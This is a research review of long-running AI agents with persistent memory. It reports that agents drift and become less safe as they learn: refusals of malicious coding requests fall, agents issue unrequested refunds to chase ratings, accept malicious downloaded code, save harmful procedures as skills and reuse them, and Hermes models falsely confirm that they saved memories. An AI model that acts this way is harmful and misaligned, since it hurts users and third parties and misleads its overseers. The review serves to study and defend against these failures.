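The scores are low partly because each task requires many steps to all be correct. GPT-5-mini made 58% of the individual purchases correctly. If each purchase were independent, it would complete about 4% of six-item tasks, but it completed only 1%. Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the travel constraints on average but never completed a trip for the whole group.

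Memory doesn't explain all of those failures. In one *MemoryArena* test, agents with their full history also received the correct results of earlier steps and short notes on how to proceed. Success rose by about 2 points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in web search and 16 in mathematics, but remained low overall. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports a similar limit for Qwen3-8B, a small model, which earned only 2.6% to 4.0% partial credit on travel with every type of memory. A travel benchmark can't show which type of memory is better when the model is unable to plan a trip.

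AgingBench seems to suggest the opposite, since GPT-6-Luna made almost no errors when given the original messages. But its questions ask for a single name or number, while a travel plan has 30 slots to fill. The extra help in MemoryArena raised the web search score to only 11%, well below the 28% that GPT-5-mini reached with ordinary keyword search, so it was not a true upper limit either. The score was probably low because the agent still had to read its whole history. He and colleagues could separate memory from planning by removing the history and supplying only the correct earlier results. Any remaining failures would then come from planning.

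## Can learning from experience make an agent less safe?

Researchers use the word "drift" for three different changes in agents that run for a long time. An agent may become less reliable, for instance by losing facts it once had. It may depart from its assigned role or mandate, as when a cautious investment agent starts to take risks. Or its safety behaviour may weaken, so that it does harmful things it would earlier have refused. These changes can occur separately. For example, an agent that consistently repeats a harmful procedure from its notes can become less safe without becoming less reliable.

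*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for a harmful change in an agent's behaviour that results from its own learning. Some of these changes require an attacker to supply the experience the agent learns from, but others can arise in ordinary use. An agent can pick up a harmful habit from customers' ratings, for example. Routine work can also make it less likely to refuse requests, which does no damage until someone makes a harmful one.

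### Ordinary work can weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues studied four things that a learning agent can change: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order in which it calls models and combines their answers. For weights, memory and workflow, they used RedCode-Gen, an existing set of 160 requests for malicious software. They gave agents these requests before and after a period of learning on harmless coding problems. The figures are percentages of requests:

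| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful code before | Harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.3 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 32.5 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3 | 11.9 | 53.1 | 75.0 |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

Refusals fell in every case, even though the learning mostly worked as intended. For example, Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed 30 of 50 software bugs with its memories and 23 without them.

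The two models with changed weights had trained by setting themselves coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues checked the 7B model's problems and solutions and found nothing harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of that model to imitate its correct solutions. On HarmBench, a broader test of harmful requests, 52% of the copy's answers were safe, compared with 64% after the original training and 71% before either round of training. Training on harmless material can therefore weaken a model's refusals. In a separate run, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

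SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures, also became less safe. It completed unsafe actions in 55% of test cases after training, up from 40% before. For example, after training it went ahead with a request to put a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare viewers, which it had previously refused.

The seemingly harmless workflow that made Qwen2.5-72B less safe makes three attempts at a problem and picks one. In an example of a malicious request that Shao and colleagues examined, it picked the most complete attempt, which was also the most harmful.

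The memory results are harder to interpret because the prompt changed along with the memory. Before learning, Qwen3-Coder-480B received a one-line description of its role. Afterwards, the prompt also included an instruction to learn from earlier successful tasks and use their strategies. That instruction, or the amount of coding material before the request, may explain part of the fall in refusals. A run with the same instruction and unrelated text would help separate these effects. Before learning, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the requests in one experiment and 36.3% in the other, so the set-up clearly matters, but the falls after learning are much larger than this difference.

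Changing the instruction helped somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told Qwen3-Coder-480B to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and it fixed as many bugs as before.

### Learning to please the customer

An agent can also learn to harm the people it works for. In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the service cases, the prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. It also listed how often each action had succeeded and described six past interactions. In one case, a customer asks about the exchange policy, and the agent issues a refund nobody requested because refunds had earned high scores. The customer doesn't get an answer and the company loses money.

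None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memories. In the run with memories that human reviewers also checked, the AI judge found Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer unsafe in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5's in 14. The reviewers disagreed with the judge on at most two cases per model.

These memories were written to make the wrong action look best, so the experiment shows how agents use a biased record but not how often they build one themselves. A simulation of 100 customer conversations examined whether an agent could develop such a bias on its own. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, started with an empty memory, and the same model played the customers and rated the service. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favour refunds. By round 60, its answers to ten test questions had become much less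 safe. This happened without an attacker, because the rating rewarded the wrong behaviour. But this is one simulation with an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case experiment with 11 newer models. Averaged over the models, these are the percentages of unsafe answers:

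| Cases | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Ten of the 11 models became less safe with memory. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers with or without it. The effect is clearest in customer service, where the other ten models went from almost never giving unsafe answers to giving them 90% to 100% of the time. In sales, many models already gave unsafe answers without memory, so experience accounts for only part of the final figure.

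Shao and colleagues suggest that results were safer in finance and medicine because requests with obvious dangers trigger a model's safety training. In their experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to go to hospital, and noted that such advice had received poor ratings in the past. In a similar case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the user and suggested deep breathing.

The effect of warnings varied by model and task. One warning cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero, but its rate in service stayed at 100%. After the warning, two other models each gave unsafe answers in two more of the ten sales cases, though this increase may be due to chance.

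Experience can also leave an agent at least as safe as before. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks, each hiding instructions in a web page. All four models resisted at least as well as with the original file, and the weakest fell for 10 attacks instead of 16. Agents on Moltbook often discuss security, and Liu and colleagues think the OpenClaw agents picked up some caution from these discussions. They tested only one rewritten file, so other agents might learn worse lessons from the same site.

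### Tools that agents write or download

Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks to test whether agents reuse their saved tools safely. For example, an agent might unpack a harmless archive and save a tool for doing so, then receive an archive that could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. Some flaws in the tools matter only if an attacker exploits them, as with the archive, but others do damage in ordinary use. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could help identify patients.

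It is unclear how much of this comes from learning, because an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues report unsafe rates of 24% to 56% for newer models, and zero before the agents began storing tools. But their measure counts only harm done through a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools would score zero however unsafely it acted.

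The risk from downloaded tools depends on an attacker. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7% of the 371 samples. In the later experiment, the 11 newer models accepted between 82% and 95%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every misleading memory, accepted 86%. A reminder to treat outside code as possibly unsafe cut Claude's acceptance rate to 3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95% to 3%, but ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 still accepted 83%. These figures measure how carefully an agent checks its downloads more than how experience changes the agent.

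### Unsafe procedures saved as skills

A saved skill can carry harm from one user's request into another's. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the procedure as the team's standard set-up. Weeks later, a colleague asks for the standard set-up. The agent finds the skill and follows it, sending the files outside the company even though the colleague asked for nothing harmful.

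Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, built SkillMisevo-Bench to test whether learning from experience can make an agent less safe. It has 525 tasks, split into 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, the agent alternates between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones until it has done nine of each, updating its skills after every three tasks. It then does three more harmless tasks in a new session, without further updates. The harness deletes the conversation, files and running programs after every task and keeps only the skill library, so harm can carry over only through a skill. They also ran a stateless control.

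The episodes use three patterns in which a useful skill can turn harmful:

- The agent saves an unsafe procedure under an ordinary label such as "monitoring", then uses it when someone asks for real monitoring.
- It saves a general template without the limits on which data or permissions are acceptable.
- It saves a whole chain of steps that collects, processes and sends data, then runs all of it for a task that needed only part.

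Mao and colleagues check separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether it retrieved one in a new session, and whether it then did harm. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, each with five methods of writing skills, and also tested Hermes with its own built-in method, making 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

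How often agents did harm depended heavily on the method used to write skills. With EvoSkill, agents did harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks, depending on the harness. With AutoSkill, the rate ranged from 15% in OpenClaw to 29% in Codex. SkillOpt also wrote unsafe skills in every harness, but its agents did no harm in the new sessions.

The count of 15 appears to include any combination with at least one harmful task. For example, SkillClaw in OpenClaw had one in 75, the same as the control. A language model judged whether each task ended in harm, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 93% of 450 attempts. Its errors imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%, so one or two harmful tasks out of 75 are weak evidence that a combination is unsafe. The rates for EvoSkill and AutoSkill are much too high for false alarms to explain.

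Learning also made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, where they completed more of the harmless tasks during learning. They did more harm on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21. A developer who chose a method only by how much useful work it produced could therefore pick a dangerous one.

To test whether malicious experience was necessary, Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. In the new session, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as much useful work. So nearly all the carried-over harm in this benchmark depends on someone making malicious requests during learning. In two combinations, average harm rose from 16% with no malicious tasks to 35% after three and 41% after nine, so an attacker may not need many. The 16% is puzzling, though, because the same two combinations averaged 4% in the test with only harmless tasks.

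### How far the skill results apply

Half of the tasks that the agents learn from are malicious, a far larger share than most agents would receive. Mao and colleagues also chose the three patterns because those patterns had produced unsafe skills in trials. The benchmark therefore shows that harm can spread through a skill library, but not how often it does in practice.

Every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks even without saved skills. A model that refused more of these tasks might save fewer unsafe procedures.

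The benchmark's feedback also matters, because for three of the five methods it counts completing a malicious request as success. EvoSkill learns only from failures, so it treats a refusal as a problem to fix, which may be why its agents did so much harm. This feedback is realistic if the person who made the request also rates the result. A company that scored the work itself would presumably count completing a malicious request as a failure.

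### Protecting the skill library

Mao and colleagues also propose a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which works both when an agent writes a skill and when it uses one. A language model reads each new skill, estimates its risk and flags unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve weighs each one's past usefulness against its risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve records a penalty for every skill the agent retrieved for it, and it removes skills with too many penalties from the library. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP tries to preserve useful steps by testing repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them.

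They tested both in OpenClaw, with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The table gives the average results for the new sessions, in percent, along with those of two existing security add-ons and a version of SafeEvolve that accounts only for usefulness.

| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 35.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve, usefulness only | 8.0 | 30.7 | 72.0 |
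| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 24.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3 | 25.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 8.7 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 11.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 32 of 150 tasks (21.3%) to 6 (4.0%), but it also reduced useful work from 53.3% to 40.7%. Mao and colleagues emphasise that usefulness changed by only 0.4 points, but that figure covers the learning period, before the new session.

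SecureClaw, which checks an agent's set-up against fixed rules, allowed seven harmful tasks, only one more than SafeEvolve, and agents using SecureClaw completed considerably more useful work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agents retrieved unsafe skills much less often, which might matter more over a period longer than three tasks. None of the protections did much to stop agents from carrying out malicious requests, which they still did at least 66% of the time during learning.

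### Departing from an investment mandate

An agent may also stop following the role it was given, without any attacker or harmful request. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models that traded a single simulated asset for 200 days. Each model played three investors: a cautious one who should protect capital, a balanced one, and an aggressive one who should seek growth. The market stayed flat, crashed or formed a bubble. Because a program generated the prices, the researchers knew the asset's true value throughout, while the agents saw only its price and other market data.

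In the flat market, they measured how far an agent's cash holdings were from a target:

departure = (1/T) Σ |Cₜ − C\*|

Here Cₜ is the share of the portfolio in cash on day t, T is the number of days, and C\* is the target, which is 1.0 for the cautious investor, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0.2 for the aggressive one. They compared agents that received their instructions once with agents that also got a reminder every day:

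| Market | Measure | Instructions once | Daily reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Average departure from the cash target | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Crash | Largest fall in the portfolio's value | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Decisions in line with the asset's true value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Reminders helped on average in the flat market and the crash but led to worse decisions in the bubble. Their effect also depended on the role. In the flat market, they brought the cautious investor closer to its target in 17 of 18 models but moved the aggressive investor further away in 16. The aggressive investor was reminded to be decisive and chase big wins, which encouraged it to trade when there was little reason to.

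In the crash, the gap between the two kinds of agent was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. Safder and colleagues conclude that a mandate loses influence as market information builds up in the model's context. But they describe the agent without reminders as stateless, meaning that each day it receives only its instructions and that day's observations. Its portfolio carries over, but market information doesn't build up in its context, and it isn't learning from stored experience.

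The gap could grow without any change in behaviour. Suppose one agent keeps 60% of its money in the asset and another keeps 40%. If the price falls by 5%, they lose 3% and 2%, a gap of one point. If it falls by 20%, they lose 12% and 8%, a gap of four points. The measure used in the crash is also the largest loss so far, which can never shrink.

The cash targets also conflict with the cautious investor's instructions, which recommend index funds, bonds and well-established companies, while the benchmark counts any holding other than cash as a departure. In a follow-up with three models, Safder and colleagues replaced the long description of the investor's character with two sentences that stated the target. In the flat market, the cautious investor held exactly the right amount of cash for all 200 days, with or without reminders.

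## How much do these tests say about deployed agents?

Deployed agents mostly learn the way these benchmarks assume, with the harness saving text and later putting some of it back into the context. But they run longer than agents in the benchmarks, get less feedback, and work in real accounts where mistakes have consequences.

### What current agents keep

Three agents from the earlier experiments have public documentation on their memory: Claude Code (Anthropic, as of November 2026), Codex (OpenAI's *Memories*, as of May 2026), and Hermes Agent (Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, as of November 2026).

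| | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Notes on the user, corrections, current projects and outside resources | Summaries, lasting entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence | 2,200 characters of notes, a user profile of 1,375 characters, skills, and all past sessions |
| Default | On in local sessions | Off | On |
| When it writes | During a session | In the background, once a conversation has been idle for a while | During a session and in a review afterwards |
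| What users can do | Read, edit or delete the files | Inspect the files, and choose for each conversation whether to use or add memories | Read, edit or delete entries, and require approval before each write |

Claude Code also reads instruction files that people write themselves and can share with a team. OpenAI advises users not to rely on editing Codex's memory files by hand.

OpenClaw's memory works differently. According to Mem0, the company that makes the memory system of the same name, OpenClaw condenses long histories automatically and consolidates memories in a three-stage process called Dreaming. Mem0 makes add-ons for both OpenClaw and Hermes, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

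Two personal agents that launched in September 2026 go further. OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents. They have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that everything a user discusses with a Dot goes into one long conversation, which the user can scroll through but not search. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta's Muse builds its own tools and edits itself. Muse keeps the user's data and credentials on a dedicated cloud machine.

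The documentation for Claude Code, Codex and Hermes describes learning through stored text. This design suggests that their model weights probably stay the same between sessions. Developers also document a slower kind of learning that all users share. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company trains ChatGPT further on conversations when users allow it. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* adds that the training data can include saved memories, and that the company doesn't train on business customers' content by default. One person's corrections could therefore influence a later model that everyone uses.

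### How test conditions differ from deployment

| Condition | Most benchmarks | Deployment | Likely effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Tens or hundreds of tasks | Weeks or months, with no fixed end | Understates both accumulated benefits and accumulated errors |
| Relatedness of tasks | Chosen by researchers | Depends on the job | Related tasks can overstate learning, and unrelated ones understate it |
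| Feedback | Often a grade or comment after every task | Occasional corrections, ratings or silence | Usually overstates learning |
| Users | One simulated user, or none | One person, a team or many customers | Hides conflicts and leaks between users |
| Model | The same throughout | Changes from time to time | Could go either way |
| Side effects | Simulated or reset | Real emails, purchases and files | Understates the cost of mistakes |
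| Weights | Usually fixed | Probably fixed between model releases | Little, until the next release |

A short stream, like the 40 questions about the product-review database, could end before an agent's memory fills up, so the benchmark would miss any details lost afterward. Nous Research estimates that Hermes's notes file holds 8 to 15 typical entries. An agent that added one entry per working day would fill it within two or three weeks, and would then have to shorten or remove something to add anything new. Hermes could still find the lost details in its past sessions, but only if it searched for them.

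It is harder to judge how the feedback in these tests compares with what deployed agents get. A user who fixes an agent's spreadsheet without telling it gives it nothing to learn from, whereas the agents in SkillFlow received a checker's notes after every task. But a user's correction can be more useful than a grade. In one of Nous Research's examples, a user tells the agent not to use `sudo`, the command for administrator rights, with the program Docker, and explains why. By contrast, the models in StreamBench learned only whether an answer was right.

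Deployed agents may also save different things from the agents in these tests. Claude Code doesn't save anything it can work out from the code, such as file locations and program structure. In the product-review database, an agent with memory can use fewer queries because it doesn't have to rediscover similar facts, such as the meaning of `vrf`. An agent that applied Claude Code's rule to databases would save little of this and show a smaller gain, even if its memory was useful for other purposes.

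Changing an agent's model can make earlier test results out of date. AgingBench found that a replacement model may lose stored facts or keep more of them. A stronger model also has less room to improve, so memory can help it less. Notes that helped the old model can hinder the new one, and Claude Code has a command that looks for instructions written for older models.

Learning by trial and error is riskier when actions have real side effects. A benchmark gives a failed attempt a score of zero and resets the environment, but a deployed agent can't unsend an email. Sheasha writes that when Meta's staff first let Muse run unattended with their inboxes and calendars, it did not always go as planned.

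Deployed agents also have protections that many benchmarks omit. Muse's contact with the outside world passes through a separate program that the agent can't override, and Dots have a separate check before they act. A test without such protections, like the experiments on unsafe skills, may overstate how often a harmful plan succeeds, though it still shows how often the agent would attempt one.

### What happened over 23 days of use

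*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on an agent that ran for one operator over 23 days and was active on 19 of them. It accepted requests by web chat and email, followed its own schedule, and stored ten kinds of records, including facts, past problems and their solutions, and planned tasks. It made 3,797 tool calls, of which 3.6% failed, and recovered from 714 model timeouts without help.

The log contains 494 entries, with 77.5% marked as successes, 19.6% as partial successes and 2.8% as failures. A language model writes these entries after each piece of work, so the figures are probably the system's own assessment of its work.

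Some of what the agent did depended on its persistent state. For example, it referred to that morning's web chat when answering an email, although nobody had told it that the two were connected. It also found a security flaw in its own harness. Sub-agents had a tool for asking the operator questions, but the tool passed their text to the main agent as if the operator had typed it. The main agent noticed odd turns in its conversations and identified the cause. The developers then replaced the tool.

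Brady chose five such episodes as illustrations from 98 log entries that matched diagnostic keywords, and did not rigorously check how often the agent's diagnoses were right. The episodes therefore show what an agent with a long memory can do, but they don't establish how reliably it does so.

We also can't tell from the deployment whether the agent improved with experience, because there was no stateless control, the agent ran on seven models, and the settings of its safety checks changed along the way. Even if a stateless copy had handled half of the 494 entries, only a difference in success rate of about 7 points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

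Nor was 23 days long enough to test how the memory ages. By default, the system loads the last 30 days of records when it starts, so no record had yet become too old to load. Its confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days, according to

cₜ = c₀ × 2^(−t/30)

where c₀ is the original confidence and t is the fact's age in days. A fact from the first day would still have had 59% of its original confidence at the end.

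According to support advice for Hermes, users most often report that the agent agreed to remember something but didn't remember it in the next session. Nous Research attributes most of these cases to the model confirming that it saved a fact without calling the memory tool, which happens often with small models. A benchmark can't detect this failure if its harness triggers every memory write. Nous Research also removed an action for replacing memories, because models used it to change one detail and erased the other facts in the same entry. ACE guards against a similar loss by editing single items. Support reports don't measure how common these problems are.

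### Permission, shared memory and recovery

Ding and colleagues' survey of always-on agents covers 435 works. It found that research has concentrated on how agents accumulate and retrieve state, with less attention to how people govern it, repair it or get rid of it. Ding and colleagues propose six questions about each stored item:

- **Authority:** What allows it to influence an action?
- **Scope:** Which users, tasks and tools may use it, and for how long?
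- **Mutability:** Can someone revise it, or does it expire?
- **Provenance:** Where did it come from, and when?
- **Recoverability:** Is it possible to undo the item and the decisions that followed from it?
- **Actionability:** Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act?

Suppose a manager tells an agent to approve invoices under $500 while she is on holiday, and the agent saves this as "approve invoices under $500". A month later, the agent retrieves the note and approves a colleague's invoice. A memory test would count the retrieval as accurate recall. But the permission has expired and may never have covered that colleague, and the note doesn't include when the permission ends or whose invoices it covers.

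Deleting the note may not solve the problem. The agent might have written a skill based on it that would keep approving invoices, and payments already made would remain. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should extend to whatever the agent derived from the deleted item, and that an operator should be able to trace what needs reversing. Their test, AOEP-v0, scores how a system changes and repairs its state instead of how well it answers questions. It is a pilot so far, and it illustrates what information about authority and origin current memory systems don't expose.

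Current products handle deletion differently. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the memories it made from them, so a user may find a note and be unable to check the conversation behind it. OpenAI says that deleting ChatGPT's memory summary and turning memory off does not delete past chats. These controls may not cover what a Dot keeps on its own computer.

Springdrift never deletes or changes a record in normal operation and works out its current state by replaying its history. This design lets an operator trace a bad memory to the moment the agent created it, but it also makes it harder to erase someone's personal details on request.

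Consent is more complicated when an agent learns about people who are not its users. Chronicle, an optional feature of Codex, builds memories from what is on the user's screen, which might include messages from colleagues who never agreed to this. It also gives attackers a way to manipulate Codex. OpenAI warns in its *Chronicle* guide that Codex may follow malicious instructions on a website the user visits.

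Sharing a memory creates further risks. Nous Research tells users not to run two Hermes agents on the same memory folder, because each would build on the other's entries until the memory contained things nobody had intended. A benchmark with one agent and one user would not expose this problem. SkillMisevo-Bench comes closer, because in it one user's unsafe skill can cause harm when another user makes a request, but it does not test who should have access to the skill.

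### What an operator could do

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. One is that evidence stays current until someone changes the system. An agent with persistent state can change from week to week without any declared update, so results from a test on its first day may no longer describe it. Operators could use several of the benchmarks' methods to keep their evidence current.

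To check for forgetting, an operator could repeat a fixed set of questions and small tasks every few weeks on a disposable copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts. Small changes in the success rate will often be noise. With 100 independent test items and a success rate of around 90%, two rounds can differ by about 8 points by chance.

To find out whether the memory helps, the operator needs a stateless control, which is the same agent running without its memory. Some products already make this possible. In Codex, a user can let one conversation read existing memories without adding to them, and stop another from reading them. Running the same tasks both ways would measure how much the memory helps. In Claude Code, an operator could turn off the model's own notes and keep the team's instruction files, which would isolate the effect of what the agent had learned for itself. The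 tasks should be new to the agent, because its notes may contain the answers to tasks it has already done.

Saving a dated copy of the agent's memory and skills each day would make repairs easier. If a probe that used to succeed now fails consistently, the operator could run it on the copy from halfway through the period, then keep halving the remaining range. With 30 daily copies, this would find the day of the change in about five rounds, provided the failure persisted once it began. Restoring the copy from the day before the change would remove the bad memory, along with anything useful the agent had learned since, but it would not undo the agent's actions in the outside world.

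Safety needs separate tests, because an agent can become more useful and less safe at the same time. After each period of learning and before each change of model, an operator could test a copy of the agent on a fixed set of harmful requests and on ordinary requests that might trigger an unsafe skill. Rare failures take many tests to detect. If an agent does no harm in 50 independent tests, the upper limit on its true rate of harm is still almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure.

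Researchers have tried most of these steps in experiments, but using them as routine checks on a deployed agent is still largely a proposal:

| Step | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat fixed probes | Zhu and colleagues did this in simulated histories with the memory frozen | Regular probes of an agent in use |
| Run a stateless copy | Asawa and colleagues and others did this in benchmarks | Regular comparisons on an operator's own tasks |
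| Save versions of the memory | Brady built this into Springdrift and used it in deployment | A measured test of recovery from a bad memory |
| Retest memory after a model change | Zhu and colleagues compared matched runs with and without the change | A routine check before each upgrade |
| Retest safety after learning | Shao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues did this in experiments | Repeated safety tests throughout deployment |
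| Set an expiry date for test results | – | Richard and colleagues propose this for military agents |

Richard and colleagues also recommend introducing an agent in stages and measuring its normal behaviour again as it changes. When no test can settle a question, they recommend that a named person take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. For an agent with persistent state, an operator could make test results expire after a set number of sessions as well as a set time, since a busy agent may change more in a week than a rarely used one does in months.
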